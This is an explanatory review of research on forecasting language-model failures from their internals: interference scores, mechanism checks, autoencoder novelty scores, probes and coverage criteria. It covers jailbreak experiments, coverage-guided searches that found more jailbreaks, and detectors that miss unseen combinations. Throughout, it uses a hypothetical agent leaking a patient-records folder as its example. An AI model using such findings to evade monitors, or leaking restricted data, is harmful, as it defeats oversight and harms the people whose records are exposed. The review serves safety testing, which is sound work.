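Adversarial Concept Search starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs far more concepts than that. Because only a few concepts are active at a time, the model can represent them with overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Under mild conditions and without noise, a suitable decoder can still recover the active concepts exactly.

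Suppose a hidden state contains two concepts with strengths x and y, and c is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The simplest way to read the first concept is to measure how far the hidden state extends along its direction, which gives x + cy. This reading includes 10% of the second concept's strength if c is 0.1 and 70% if c is 0.7. At 70%, a later layer could easily confuse the two concepts.

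A better decoder can use both directions to cancel the overlap, but this multiplies the effect of random noise by

1 / √(1 − c²)

The factor is 1.005 for a cosine of 0.1 and 1.40 for a cosine of 0.7, so even the larger overlap would cause an ideal decoder little trouble. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the model's later layers decode imperfectly. That is plausible, but Lu and colleagues assume it without testing it. They also prove that an upper limit on an imperfect decoder's error rises with the overlap. This gives a reason to expect more mistakes where directions overlap, but no estimate of how many.

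### The interference score

Lu and colleagues give each combination a score for compositional interference, or CI:

CI = max over i of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over every j except i

Here n is the number of directions in the combination, and aᵢ and aⱼ are two of them. For each direction, the formula adds up that direction's overlaps with all the others and divides the sum by n, and the score is the largest result.

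A combination of two concepts has only one overlap, and n is 2, so the score is half the cosine. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a pair with a cosine of 0.7 scores 0.35. The method predicts that the model is more likely to fail on the second pair, but it doesn't predict a failure rate for either.

To score the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", the researchers run the model on "author of *1984*" and, separately, on "birth year of George Orwell". They save the hidden state at the last token of each, at a layer near the middle of the network. They subtract the average hidden state for similar prompts from each one, then calculate the cosine between the two results, without ever running the combined question. For Atlas, a tester would do the same with "what Atlas holds" and "the rule on sharing patient records".

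The tester would still need to run some combinations, because Lu and colleagues choose the layer by checking which one works best on 10% of the combined questions. Without the subtraction, the hidden states mostly reflect what kind of prompt the model is reading, and more overlap goes with more correct answers instead of fewer. Lu and colleagues explain that overlap predicts failure within each kind of prompt, but that the kinds differ in both overlap and difficulty, so pooling them hides the pattern. Their explanation is reasonable, but for one of their models they identified the kinds of prompt by looking at plots, and an agent's long, mixed context would be harder to sort.

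The score is also the same whichever fact comes first, whereas in the two-hop circuit the second fact has to be familiar. Interference is therefore a different explanation for failed combinations, not another measure of that circuit.

### How well the score ranked failures

Lu and colleagues evaluate their rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). As a tester works down the list of questions from highest interference to lowest, precision is the share of questions checked so far that the model got wrong, and recall is the share of all its wrong answers found so far. The PR-AUC is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the model's failure rate.

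They first tested the score on SCAN, the toy command language, using small transformers trained on 4 to 80% of the commands. They then tested pretrained models on two-hop questions, counting only those where the model could answer both parts. Finally, they tested whether models could recall facts in ten languages other than English, treating the fact and the language as the two parts. They measured the overlap between the English version of the fact and a set of directions typical of text in the other language. The table shows selected results.

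| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands in training | Small transformer, width 12 | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 8% of commands in training | Small transformer, width 64 | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-hop questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
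| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.587 | 0.650 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Ranking by interference nearly always beat a random ranking, though often only slightly. The SCAN model with a width of 64 is the most encouraging case for safety, because it failed on only 4.3% of commands and ranking by interference more than tripled the random ranking's score. A good agent may well act unsafely less than 1% of the time, but when models failed that rarely, there were too few failures to evaluate the ranking reliably. In three such settings, the relationship between interference and failure was slightly reversed.

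The ranking did worse than chance in only one of the 30 combinations of model and language, Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, whose training included a lot of Chinese text, stores some facts directly in Chinese. For those facts it would have nothing to combine, so the overlap between the English fact and the Chinese language would be irrelevant. They didn't test this explanation, but a similar problem could arise with agents. If an agent has learned "never share Atlas" as a single fact, a tester who measures the overlap between Atlas's contents and the rule is measuring a step that the agent skips.

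### Why a correlation of −0.855 overstates the prediction

Lu and colleagues sorted two-hop questions by interference, divided them into bins, and found a correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy across the bins for Llama 3.2 3B. (An appendix gives 0.885, with the opposite sign because the ranking is reversed.) Across individual questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was only −0.210.

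Both figures can be right because averaging over a bin removes most of the variation between questions. Suppose there are ten equal bins, and accuracy rises in even steps from 8% in the bin with the most interference to 35% in the bin with the least. The ten averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation across bins is −1. But the model fails on 92% of the questions in the worst bin and 65% in the best, so a question's bin is a weak predictor of whether the model will get it right. The correlation for single questions in this example is about −0.21, the same as for Llama.

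The other two models show the same contrast. The correlation for single questions was −0.146 for OLMo and −0.207 for Qwen, while the binned correlations were about 0.9 in magnitude. A tester can make some use of such a ranking to choose 200 risky pairs out of 2,000, but not to tell whether the agent will share Atlas.

### Is the score measuring anything more than difficulty?

A high score might simply mark questions that are hard for every model. On SCAN, Lu and colleagues ruled out some simple versions of this explanation. The ranking still generally predicted failure among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 settings, interference was more strongly related to failure than either how often the words appeared in the training data or how often they appeared together.

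An experiment by Lu and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They compared 75 small models trained on exactly the same data from different random starting points, and predicted each model's failures from its own interference scores and from each of the other models' scores. On average, a model's own scores predicted its failures better than about 55% of the other models' scores did, where chance would be 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but most of what the scores measure seems to be common to all models trained on the same data.

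That matters because other models' failures are an easier guide to what models in general find hard, and the study of real software issues showed that they are a good one. For pretrained models, Lu and colleagues compared interference with the overall failure rate and with other measures of overlap, but not with other models' failures. Their results are good evidence that the geometry of the parts carries some information about failures, but they don't yet show that a tester needs it.

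### Checking the steps behind an answer

Predicting failures is easier once the model has been given the question. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to tell whether an answer is right by checking whether the model reached it in its usual way. One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A model can solve it by checking separately whether the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one, then combining the results.

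The researchers first use familiar questions that the model answers correctly to find where it stores such an intermediate result. They copy part of a hidden state from one question into another, and look for the part whose replacement changes the answer the way a different intermediate result should.

The main method, counterfactual simulation, then takes the stored result from a new question and inserts it into several of the familiar ones. If the model's answers to those questions match the inserted result, it probably used the same mechanism to answer the new question, and that answer is likely to be right. The score depends on how consistently this happens across the familiar questions. The other method, value probing, needs less computation. It trains a simple classifier to read the stored result and predicts a mistake when the classifier is unsure.

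Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which is useful when failures are rare. But both require the researchers to know how a correct solution works.

The researchers tested the methods mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using five tasks. Besides PriceTag, these were IOI (working out which person in a sentence receives something), RAVEL (facts about entities), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and UnlearnHP (following an instruction to answer as if the model didn't know the Harry Potter books). They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer but did lower accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones before and after one such change. The scores in the last column are based on the probability the model gave its own answer, using whichever version of that measure scored best.

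| Task | Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | New currency format | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| IOI | New language | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.77 |
| RAVEL | New worked examples | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.74 |
| MMLU | Distracting text | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.77 |
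| UnlearnHP | Rewording | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.74 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes that the researchers tried. Its advantage was largest on IOI and PriceTag, where they knew the mechanism well. On familiar MMLU questions, which have little in common except their multiple-choice format, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor.

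UnlearnHP is the closest of these tasks to a company rule, because the model has to hold back something it knows. On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation predicted failures on this task well, but rewording the prompt removed most of its advantage over predictions based on confidence. Researchers only partly understand the mechanism behind UnlearnHP, and they would probably understand the one behind "don't let patient records leave the company" even less.

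These methods can't predict which of 2,000 pairs the model will get wrong, because they need the question and, for counterfactual simulation, the model's answer too. They could be more useful as a check just before an agent acts. The software around the agent could pause a tool call while it tests whether the decision came from the usual mechanism. Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of compute, because it reruns the model for each familiar question it inserts the stored result into.

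A competition is now applying the same idea to harder problems. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive a mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still solve it after specified changes. Before the competition began, the organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used the model's hidden state at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the second method may not be better. Both are far from reliable enough to replace testing the model on the changed problem.

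### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A model can get every familiar case right and still have learned the wrong rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a model's internals can reveal this. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like "(())()", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two totals. The two rules give different results for a string such as "))((", which has equal totals but is not properly nested.

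All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On strings like "))((", 66 models accepted everything, as a model that only compares the number of opening and closing parentheses would. Another 28 rejected at least 90%, as a model that checks nesting would. The rest fell in between.

Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes at a given position. In some models, a head at the end of the string consistently distinguished the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, and familiar strings were enough to reveal this pattern. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the wrongly ordered strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

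A simple predictor is again hard to beat. On models set aside for testing, the attention pattern predicted which ones would check nesting with an AUROC of 0.85, while a predictor based only on the models' settings, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. But when the test models had a combination of settings missing from its training data, the settings-based predictor fell to 0.54, while the attention pattern still reached 0.73. Internals were therefore most useful when past experience with similar models was lacking, as it often is for someone testing a new release.

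Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammatical rule moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Having an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted whether a model followed the grammatical rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

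Other researchers have looked for a single number that predicts how well a whole model will handle new combinations. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) measures how consistently a model's hidden states combine. Its measure, homomorphism error, is high when "twice" changes the representation of "walk" very differently from that of "jump". In small transformers trained on a version of SCAN with noise added, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* reports a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and a score for circuit modularity across four transformer designs and two benchmarks.

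The two studies may disagree about how much architecture matters. An earlier version of An and Du's work, *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, reports that architecture had minimal impact, but in the modularity study some architectures became modular earlier in training than others. A developer could use either score to help choose between two models, but a tester couldn't use them to decide whether to start with Atlas or another folder. An and Du's method also needs hidden states from combined examples, as Lu and colleagues point out.

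### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by ablation, disabling a component to see whether the behavior changes. Li and colleagues did this for the attention patterns that had predicted the models' rules. In the 59 English models with the predictive head, replacing its pattern with uniform attention changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The models evidently didn't depend on the pattern, even though it was a good sign of their rule.

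When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in all heads of the bracket models, models with one type of nesting-related head got worse at rejecting wrongly ordered strings, but models with the other type got better. The second type of head had been a sign that a model followed the correct rule, even though it interfered with applying that rule.

This result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, and a forecast has to use their behavior on familiar ones. About a quarter of the second type behaved differently on the two kinds of string. When the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to make both types of model follow the nesting rule less. The English models are therefore the better evidence that a pattern can be predictive without being a cause.

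Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since features with a causal role in the answer were by far the best predictors once the prompts changed. But they were predicting which answers one model would get right, whereas Li and colleagues compared many models to predict which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule can show which models have learned it, even if it doesn't help them apply it. A causal role isn't enough for prediction either, because Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

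Ablation is also an imperfect test of causes. Flattening the bracket models' attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have wrongly concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

If agents that attend strongly to the rule about patient records usually obey it, a tester can use that attention as a sign of which agents need more testing, without proving that it causes obedience. A developer who wants to make an agent safer by strengthening its attention to the rule does need that proof. Even the tester should be cautious, because if the attention is only a side effect, it may disappear after a change in training that leaves the agent's behavior the same. Li and colleagues could check their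 own sign against hundreds of similar models, but nobody has hundreds of versions of a commercial agent to check against.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Instead of predicting a particular mistake, a monitor could warn that the model is on unfamiliar ground. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to describe each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They expected an unfamiliar input to need more concepts, to leave more of the hidden state unexplained, or both. Their "energy score" combines the two:

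F = (unexplained part) / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The unexplained part is the squared error of the autoencoder's description, and s is its typical size on the training data. In the sum, zᵢ is how strongly concept i is active and pᵢ is how often it was active in training, so rare concepts add the most.

In a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors, putting an error in every word increased the number of active concepts by nearly 30%. Typing errors also make larger models less accurate. With errors in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. But the energy score separates inputs only roughly. With errors in half the words, the small model's average score was only about 8% higher than for the same text without errors.

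Suresh and colleagues are unusual in also studying unsafe behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts and looked at the 100 concepts most closely associated with success. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these on average, and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some of that gap is expected because the researchers chose the concepts for their association with success. Successful prompts also activated more concepts overall, which is more informative.

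They then trained the model so that successful jailbreaks produced concept activations like those of unsuccessful ones. On prompts the model hadn't seen, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But the training pushed the model toward the state it is in when it refuses, which should produce refusals regardless of why the jailbreaks had worked. So the result, though impressive as a defense, doesn't show that jailbreaks work because they are unfamiliar.

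Like the methods of Huang and colleagues, the energy score needs the actual prompt, so it can't show in advance which combinations to test. It might also miss Atlas, since nothing in the request itself is odd.

### Why detectors can fail on the combinations that matter

A detector trained on known cases may have the same weakness on new combinations as the model it monitors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens to sparse autoencoders and to linear probes, which detect a concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Suppose a company trains a probe to detect patient records, and in all its examples the person asking for them works at the clinic. The probe can do well on these examples by detecting clinic staff instead. It will then miss the patient records when an office mover asks for them, which is the new combination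 the company was worried about.

Superposition, in which the directions for different concepts overlap, adds another problem. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, may be unable to separate two concepts even though the hidden state contains enough information to do so. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model has a million concepts, with 100 active at once, a suitable nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 numbers, while a linear probe would need about 20,000. Hidden states often have about 4,000, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but too few for the linear probe.

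The experiments used artificial data in which every concept was known, and left certain combinations out of the training set. A method that knew the true direction of every concept, and solved each case from scratch, detected the target concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, so new combinations can be read. Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary but solving each case from scratch hardly improved the results, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Learning better directions worked with up to about 500 concepts, where it raised accuracy on new combinations to 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, that method failed too.

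Barin-Pacela and colleagues demonstrated the failure only on artificial data. They also tested their methods on two real language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, but they used ordinary text because no public benchmark leaves out known combinations of concepts in natural language. On Gemma, the methods' average accuracies were all between 94.6% and 95.8%. This is a reason to distrust good results from a detector tested only on ordinary text, which may not reveal important differences between methods.

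Lu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not using an autoencoder. They use the hidden state for a phrase such as "birth year of George Orwell" as the concept's direction. But this hidden state also contains much else, so their results depend heavily on subtracting the right average.

### From wrong answers to unsafe actions

Most of these studies predict wrong answers, not unsafe actions. Their models get brackets wrong, or fail to give a capital city in Korean or an author's year of birth. The evidence supports the claims that trained transformers have trouble with certain combinations and that their internals give some advance indication of which ones. It comes mainly from models trained from scratch on toy tasks and from open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. None of the studies tested an agent with tools or checked whether ordinary safety evaluations would have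 missed the failures.

The jailbreak experiment by Suresh and colleagues is the main exception, though it tested a model's written replies to hostile prompts. Gupta and colleagues came closer to studying agents by predicting unsafe tool calls from a refusal-related pattern in the hidden states. But they measured the pattern while the model was processing the harmful request, so their method also detected trouble rather than forecasting it.

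Interference could at best predict when an agent will fail to connect what Atlas holds with the rule about it, not other ways the agent might break that rule. Writing out the reasoning might also change which pairs are risky. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference could accumulate over a reasoning model's steps, but they haven't tested such a model.

A company with access to its model's weights could test whether the score is useful. It would rank its 2,000 pairs by interference, then rank them again by how often a few other models fail to connect the folder with the rule. It would then give the agent real jobs involving the top 100 pairs from each list and 100 random pairs, and count how often the agent shared a folder it shouldn't have. If the pairs chosen by interference led to more unsafe sharing than those chosen by the other models' failures, the company would have evidence that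 its own model's geometry provides information about failures that a simple measure of difficulty doesn't.

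## Can measurements of a model's internals show what its safety tests have left out?

Testers can use a ranking of risky combinations to decide where to start, but not to find what they have left untested. In ordinary software, they can find such gaps with code coverage, a record of which parts of a program ran during the tests. Suppose a program checks whether a folder is restricted, then either shares it or refuses. If every test uses an unrestricted folder, the record will show that the refusal code never ran, and the tester will know to add a test with a restricted folder.

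Full coverage doesn't show that a program is correct. If a program divides the size of a folder by the number of files in it, tests can run every line without revealing that it crashes on an empty folder. But code that never ran is untested, so a gap in coverage does show that the tests missed something. Researchers have looked for a coverage criterion for neural networks whose gaps would similarly point to possible failures. A coverage criterion is a rule that measures how much of a defined space a set of tests has exercised.

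### Counting active neurons

A neural network has no separate lines of code for separate cases. Every input goes through the same operations, and only the numbers differ. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, trace the usual substitute to DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017 that counted neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer outputs, and a test covers it if the number exceeds a chosen threshold:

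neuron coverage = (neurons above the threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Researchers have since proposed many variants, including one that counts only the neurons that a test pushes above their highest value on the training data.

The best-known criticism of neuron coverage is that tests with higher coverage don't necessarily find more faults. An unusual input can activate new neurons whether or not the model handles it correctly. Ren and colleagues tested this on language models, mainly Llama 2 7B and two older ones, BERT and T5. They took 5,000 texts that a model had handled correctly and added 5,000 copies with small changes, such as a typing error. In one version of the experiment, the changes caused the model to make mistakes, while in the other, similar changes left its answers correct.

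The copies that caused mistakes added only slightly more coverage than the harmless ones, which suggests that coverage does not track faults. In decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT and Llama, the copies that caused mistakes raised the share of neurons above their training maximum by 22.6 percentage points, and the harmless copies raised it by 21.8. Across all the criteria, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from mistakes at 0.32%.

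Coverage can also reach its maximum too early. At the lowest threshold, the original 5,000 texts already activated all of BERT's neurons. A tester relying on that measure would have concluded that nothing was left to test, although thousands of slightly altered texts still caused mistakes.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. They correctly ranked sets of tests from least to most varied in 26 of 33 cases, and in 30 of 33 when the sets differed mainly in how many categories they included. Coverage can therefore show that the tests in a large set are nearly all alike, but testers can often see that by reading the tests.

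### What jailbreak prompts activate

An earlier study of jailbreak prompts seems more encouraging. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried five coverage criteria on four models, the largest being Gemma 2 27B. They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the attention layers of Llama 2 7B, neuron coverage rose by 3% with the paraphrases and 19% with the jailbreaks.

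This comparison has no harmless prompts as unusual as the jailbreaks, which often use elaborate templates and instructions. Coverage rose even more, by 24%, in Pythia 12B, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around. The extra coverage may therefore reflect the odd form of the prompts rather than a failure of the model's safeguards.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognize jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each part of the network. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% across three models, and it recognized some kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. It could make a good filter, but it only separates jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, so it doesn't show testers which situations they have missed.

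Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to improve on neuron coverage by ignoring most of what the neurons do. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model and find the 64 directions along which its hidden states vary most. They treat these directions as safety concepts. A new prompt x activates the concept with direction v by

f(x) = v · (h(x) − m)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state and m is the average hidden state of the 100 prompts. RACC has six criteria based on these activations. One of them, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of concepts that at least one prompt activates together.

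The table shows how coverage changed when the researchers added different kinds of prompts to a starting set of harmful ones. The figures are averages over three models of about 7 billion parameters each, from the Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
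|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +8.8% | +5.8% | +7.9% | +11.0% |
| Paraphrases | +7.8% | +1.7% | +21.7% | +6.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% | +43.3% | +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +7.7% | +12.9% | +17.9% |

Harmless prompts inflated neuron coverage but barely changed RACC. RACC also responded to variety, rising by 52% when Wei and colleagues spread 100 prompts over ten categories of harm instead of two, while the neuron criteria rose by 1%. The evidence that RACC responds specifically to successful attacks is weaker. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks added only slightly more coverage than other harmful prompts, and on ORBench the two added almost the same amount with the larger Vicuna 13B.

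Pairwise concept coverage is the criterion closest to the problem of combinations, but it had problems too. On Qwen, the starting prompts already covered nearly every pair, so coverage could hardly increase. On Vicuna 7B, the prompt that added the most new pairs was barely an attack, since it only asked how the model protects user data from hackers.

Wei and colleagues also used RACC to sort prompts. In one experiment, half of the candidates were paraphrases or harmless prompts. On SorryBench, up to 75% of the prompts in the half that RACC ranked highest were useful, compared with 25% for neuron coverage. Choosing at random would have given about 50%, so neuron coverage did worse than chance. In another experiment, 70% of the candidates were jailbreak attempts that had failed. The half that RACC ranked highest contained 110 to 115 successful attempts, compared with 89 for neuron coverage.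 RACC could save a red team time, but the researchers already knew which prompts worked, so neither experiment found a new failure.

More seriously, RACC is designed to ignore prompts that look harmless, such as the request to share the Atlas folder. Its results also depend on which harms appear in the first 100 prompts. When the test prompts came from other categories, coverage was 25% lower. Wei and colleagues regard this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures the chosen harms. But a tester would already have to know about failures like Atlas to include them among the 100.

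### Searching for new failures

Two experiments used coverage to find new failures. In a small test on Llama 2 7B, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite five jailbreak prompts over five rounds. Each later round started from the versions that had raised coverage most. For comparison, they ran the same search with the versions chosen at random. Each search produced 250 prompts.

The counts for the last round were 32 successful jailbreaks for the search guided by coverage and 12 for the search without it. The paper doesn't say whether these are running totals. If they are, the guided search found 2.7 times as many jailbreaks, and if each round was counted separately, it found about three times as many.

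This is the best evidence that coverage can help find new safety failures, but it comes from one model released in 2023. Jailbreak prompts also have high coverage already, so choosing the rewrites with the highest coverage may have just kept those that still resembled a jailbreak. In that case, the search found more examples of a known weakness rather than a new one in an untested part of the network.

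Ren and colleagues ran a larger search, for mistakes in classifying text. They made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 mistakes. When the researchers kept any text that raised at least one of three coverage measures and altered it further, they found 2,045 mistakes. Using only one of the measures, they found between 1,604 and 1,815.

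The rate of mistakes rose from 15.9% to 20.5%, a real but modest gain. Some of the gain may come from heavier editing, because the guided search kept altering texts it had already altered, while the random search seems to have altered only the originals. Measuring coverage also takes computation that a random search could use to try more texts.

### Covering combinations without looking inside

Testers can also measure how well their tests cover the possible situations, instead of how well they cover the network. In combinatorial testing, they list the factors that might matter, then choose tests that include every combination of values for any two factors, or any three. The method works well if most faults depend on only a few factors.

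Suppose an agent has 12 tools and handles 10 types of data at 8 permission levels. That makes 960 combinations but only 296 pairs: 120 of a tool and a data type, 96 of a tool and a permission level, and 80 of a data type and a permission level. Each test covers three pairs, and 120 tests can cover all 296. The tester numbers each list from 0 and tries every tool once with every data type. For each test, the tester adds the tool's number to the data type's number and divides by 8. The remainder is the number of the permission level to use.

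These tests leave 840 of the 960 triples untested. How much that matters depends on what causes the failures. Suppose 48 triples fail because the agent mishandles six pairs of tool and data type at every permission level. The 120 tests are certain to reveal all six problems, whereas 120 random tests would miss each one about a third of the time. But if each of the 48 failures requires a particular tool, data type and permission level, the 120 tests will find about six of them, no more than random tests would.

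The transfer hypothesis predicts failures that depend on all three factors. For example, copying the Atlas folder to a drive during a backup does harm only if outsiders can open the drive. Tests can cover every pair without including that triple.

A good ranking of the combinations would help more. If the company can run only 96 tests and chooses them at random, it will find about 5 of the 48 failures. With a ranking that triples the failure rate among the chosen combinations, from 5% to 15%, it will find about 14. Compositional interference is one candidate for such a ranking. If the ranking raised the failure rate only as much as coverage did in the search by Ren and colleagues, the company would find about 6.

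Even the better ranking leaves 34 failures undiscovered, and it makes the overall risk harder to judge. Random tests give a fair estimate of the 5% failure rate, whereas the ranked tests fail 15% of the time because the tester picked cases that seemed likely to fail. A company that wants to know both where and how often its agent fails should keep some of its tests random.

With automated tests, the company could try all 960 combinations, but adding 10 ways of wording the request and 20 possible histories would raise the total to 192,000. Covering every pair could still take as few as 240 tests, one for each tool with each history. Agents also don't always act the same way twice. If an agent shares the Atlas folder in one run out of ten, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten.

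Combinatorial coverage has the advantage that testers can see what a gap consists of, such as the backup tool never having been tried with patient records. But it includes only the factors they thought to list. If nobody lists the agent's history as a factor, the company can test all 960 combinations without discovering that a summary sometimes drops the rule.

Measurements of internals might reveal a factor that nobody had listed, but researchers have not yet shown that they do. For choosing tests, the three studies compared their measures only with random choice or other neuron measures, not with simple methods that need no access to the network. For example, the half of the jailbreak attempts that RACC ranked highest included about 38 of SorryBench's 44 categories of harm, but a tester could have used the prompts' category labels to spread the choices across categories.

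Researchers have also applied combinatorial testing to neurons by requiring tests to produce every pattern of active and inactive neurons within each small group. Ren and colleagues left this method out because the number of patterns grows too quickly. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 34 million patterns for pairs and 92 billion for triples.

### When is a combination really new?

Some of the 960 combinations may be equivalent. If "view only" and "comment only" permissions always call for the same action, an agent trained on one can pass tests on the other without combining anything in a new way. Pruthi and colleagues found this effect in their small transformers. In models that gave only a final answer, accuracy on new sequences of text operations rose from almost zero to about 80% as the share with an equivalent in the training data rose from none to all.

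Measured accuracy on new sequences depends on how often two sequences must give the same result to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues normally set this threshold at 1% of inputs, so even a slight overlap in results kept a test sequence from counting as new, and accuracy was 4%. When they raised the threshold to 95%, many partial equivalents counted as new, and accuracy rose to 84%. A developer who removes only exact duplicates from a test could therefore conclude that a model handles new combinations well when it can hardly handle them at all.

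Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, which is how well the training data cover the positions and neighbors that each operation has in the tests. For positions, they measure the gap as

D = (1/k) × Σ KL(test frequencies at position i ‖ training frequencies at position i)

where k is the number of positions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the frequencies match and grows when the tests often use an operation in a position where it was rare in training. Suppose that 90% of an agent's training jobs began by opening a folder and 10% by sharing it, but the tests are split evenly. The divergence for the first position is then

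0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

Accuracy fell steadily as the gap grew, even in models that wrote out the result of every operation and were nearly perfect on new sequences when the gap was small. So writing out the steps doesn't guarantee accuracy when a familiar operation appears in an unfamiliar position. By analogy, an agent that has nearly always opened folders before sharing them may do worse on a job that begins with sharing.

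There is some evidence that equivalence matters in pretrained models too. Pruthi and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on new programs improved substantially if the training included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. This was also true when random strings replaced the function names, so the model was not just matching names to outputs. The researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only explanation, because real programs differ in too many other ways.

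Measuring module coverage requires the training data but not the model's internals. Outside testers rarely have a commercial model's training data, but the developer does. The developer could count how often each tool appeared with each data type and permission level in the agent's tool-use training examples, then test the rarest combinations first. The safety value of a list of rare combinations is still a guess, because none of these experiments involved unsafe behavior. But the list would take little effort to make and would be easier to interpret than a list of inactive neurons.

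### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the agent refuses to share the Atlas folder in every test. It may have connected the folder's contents with the rule about patient records, learned that this folder is off limits, or learned to refuse every request that involves a contractor. *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, calls this problem compositional underdetermination. An agent's success on a task that requires combining things can fit several conflicting explanations of how it plans, uses tools or applies safety constraints.

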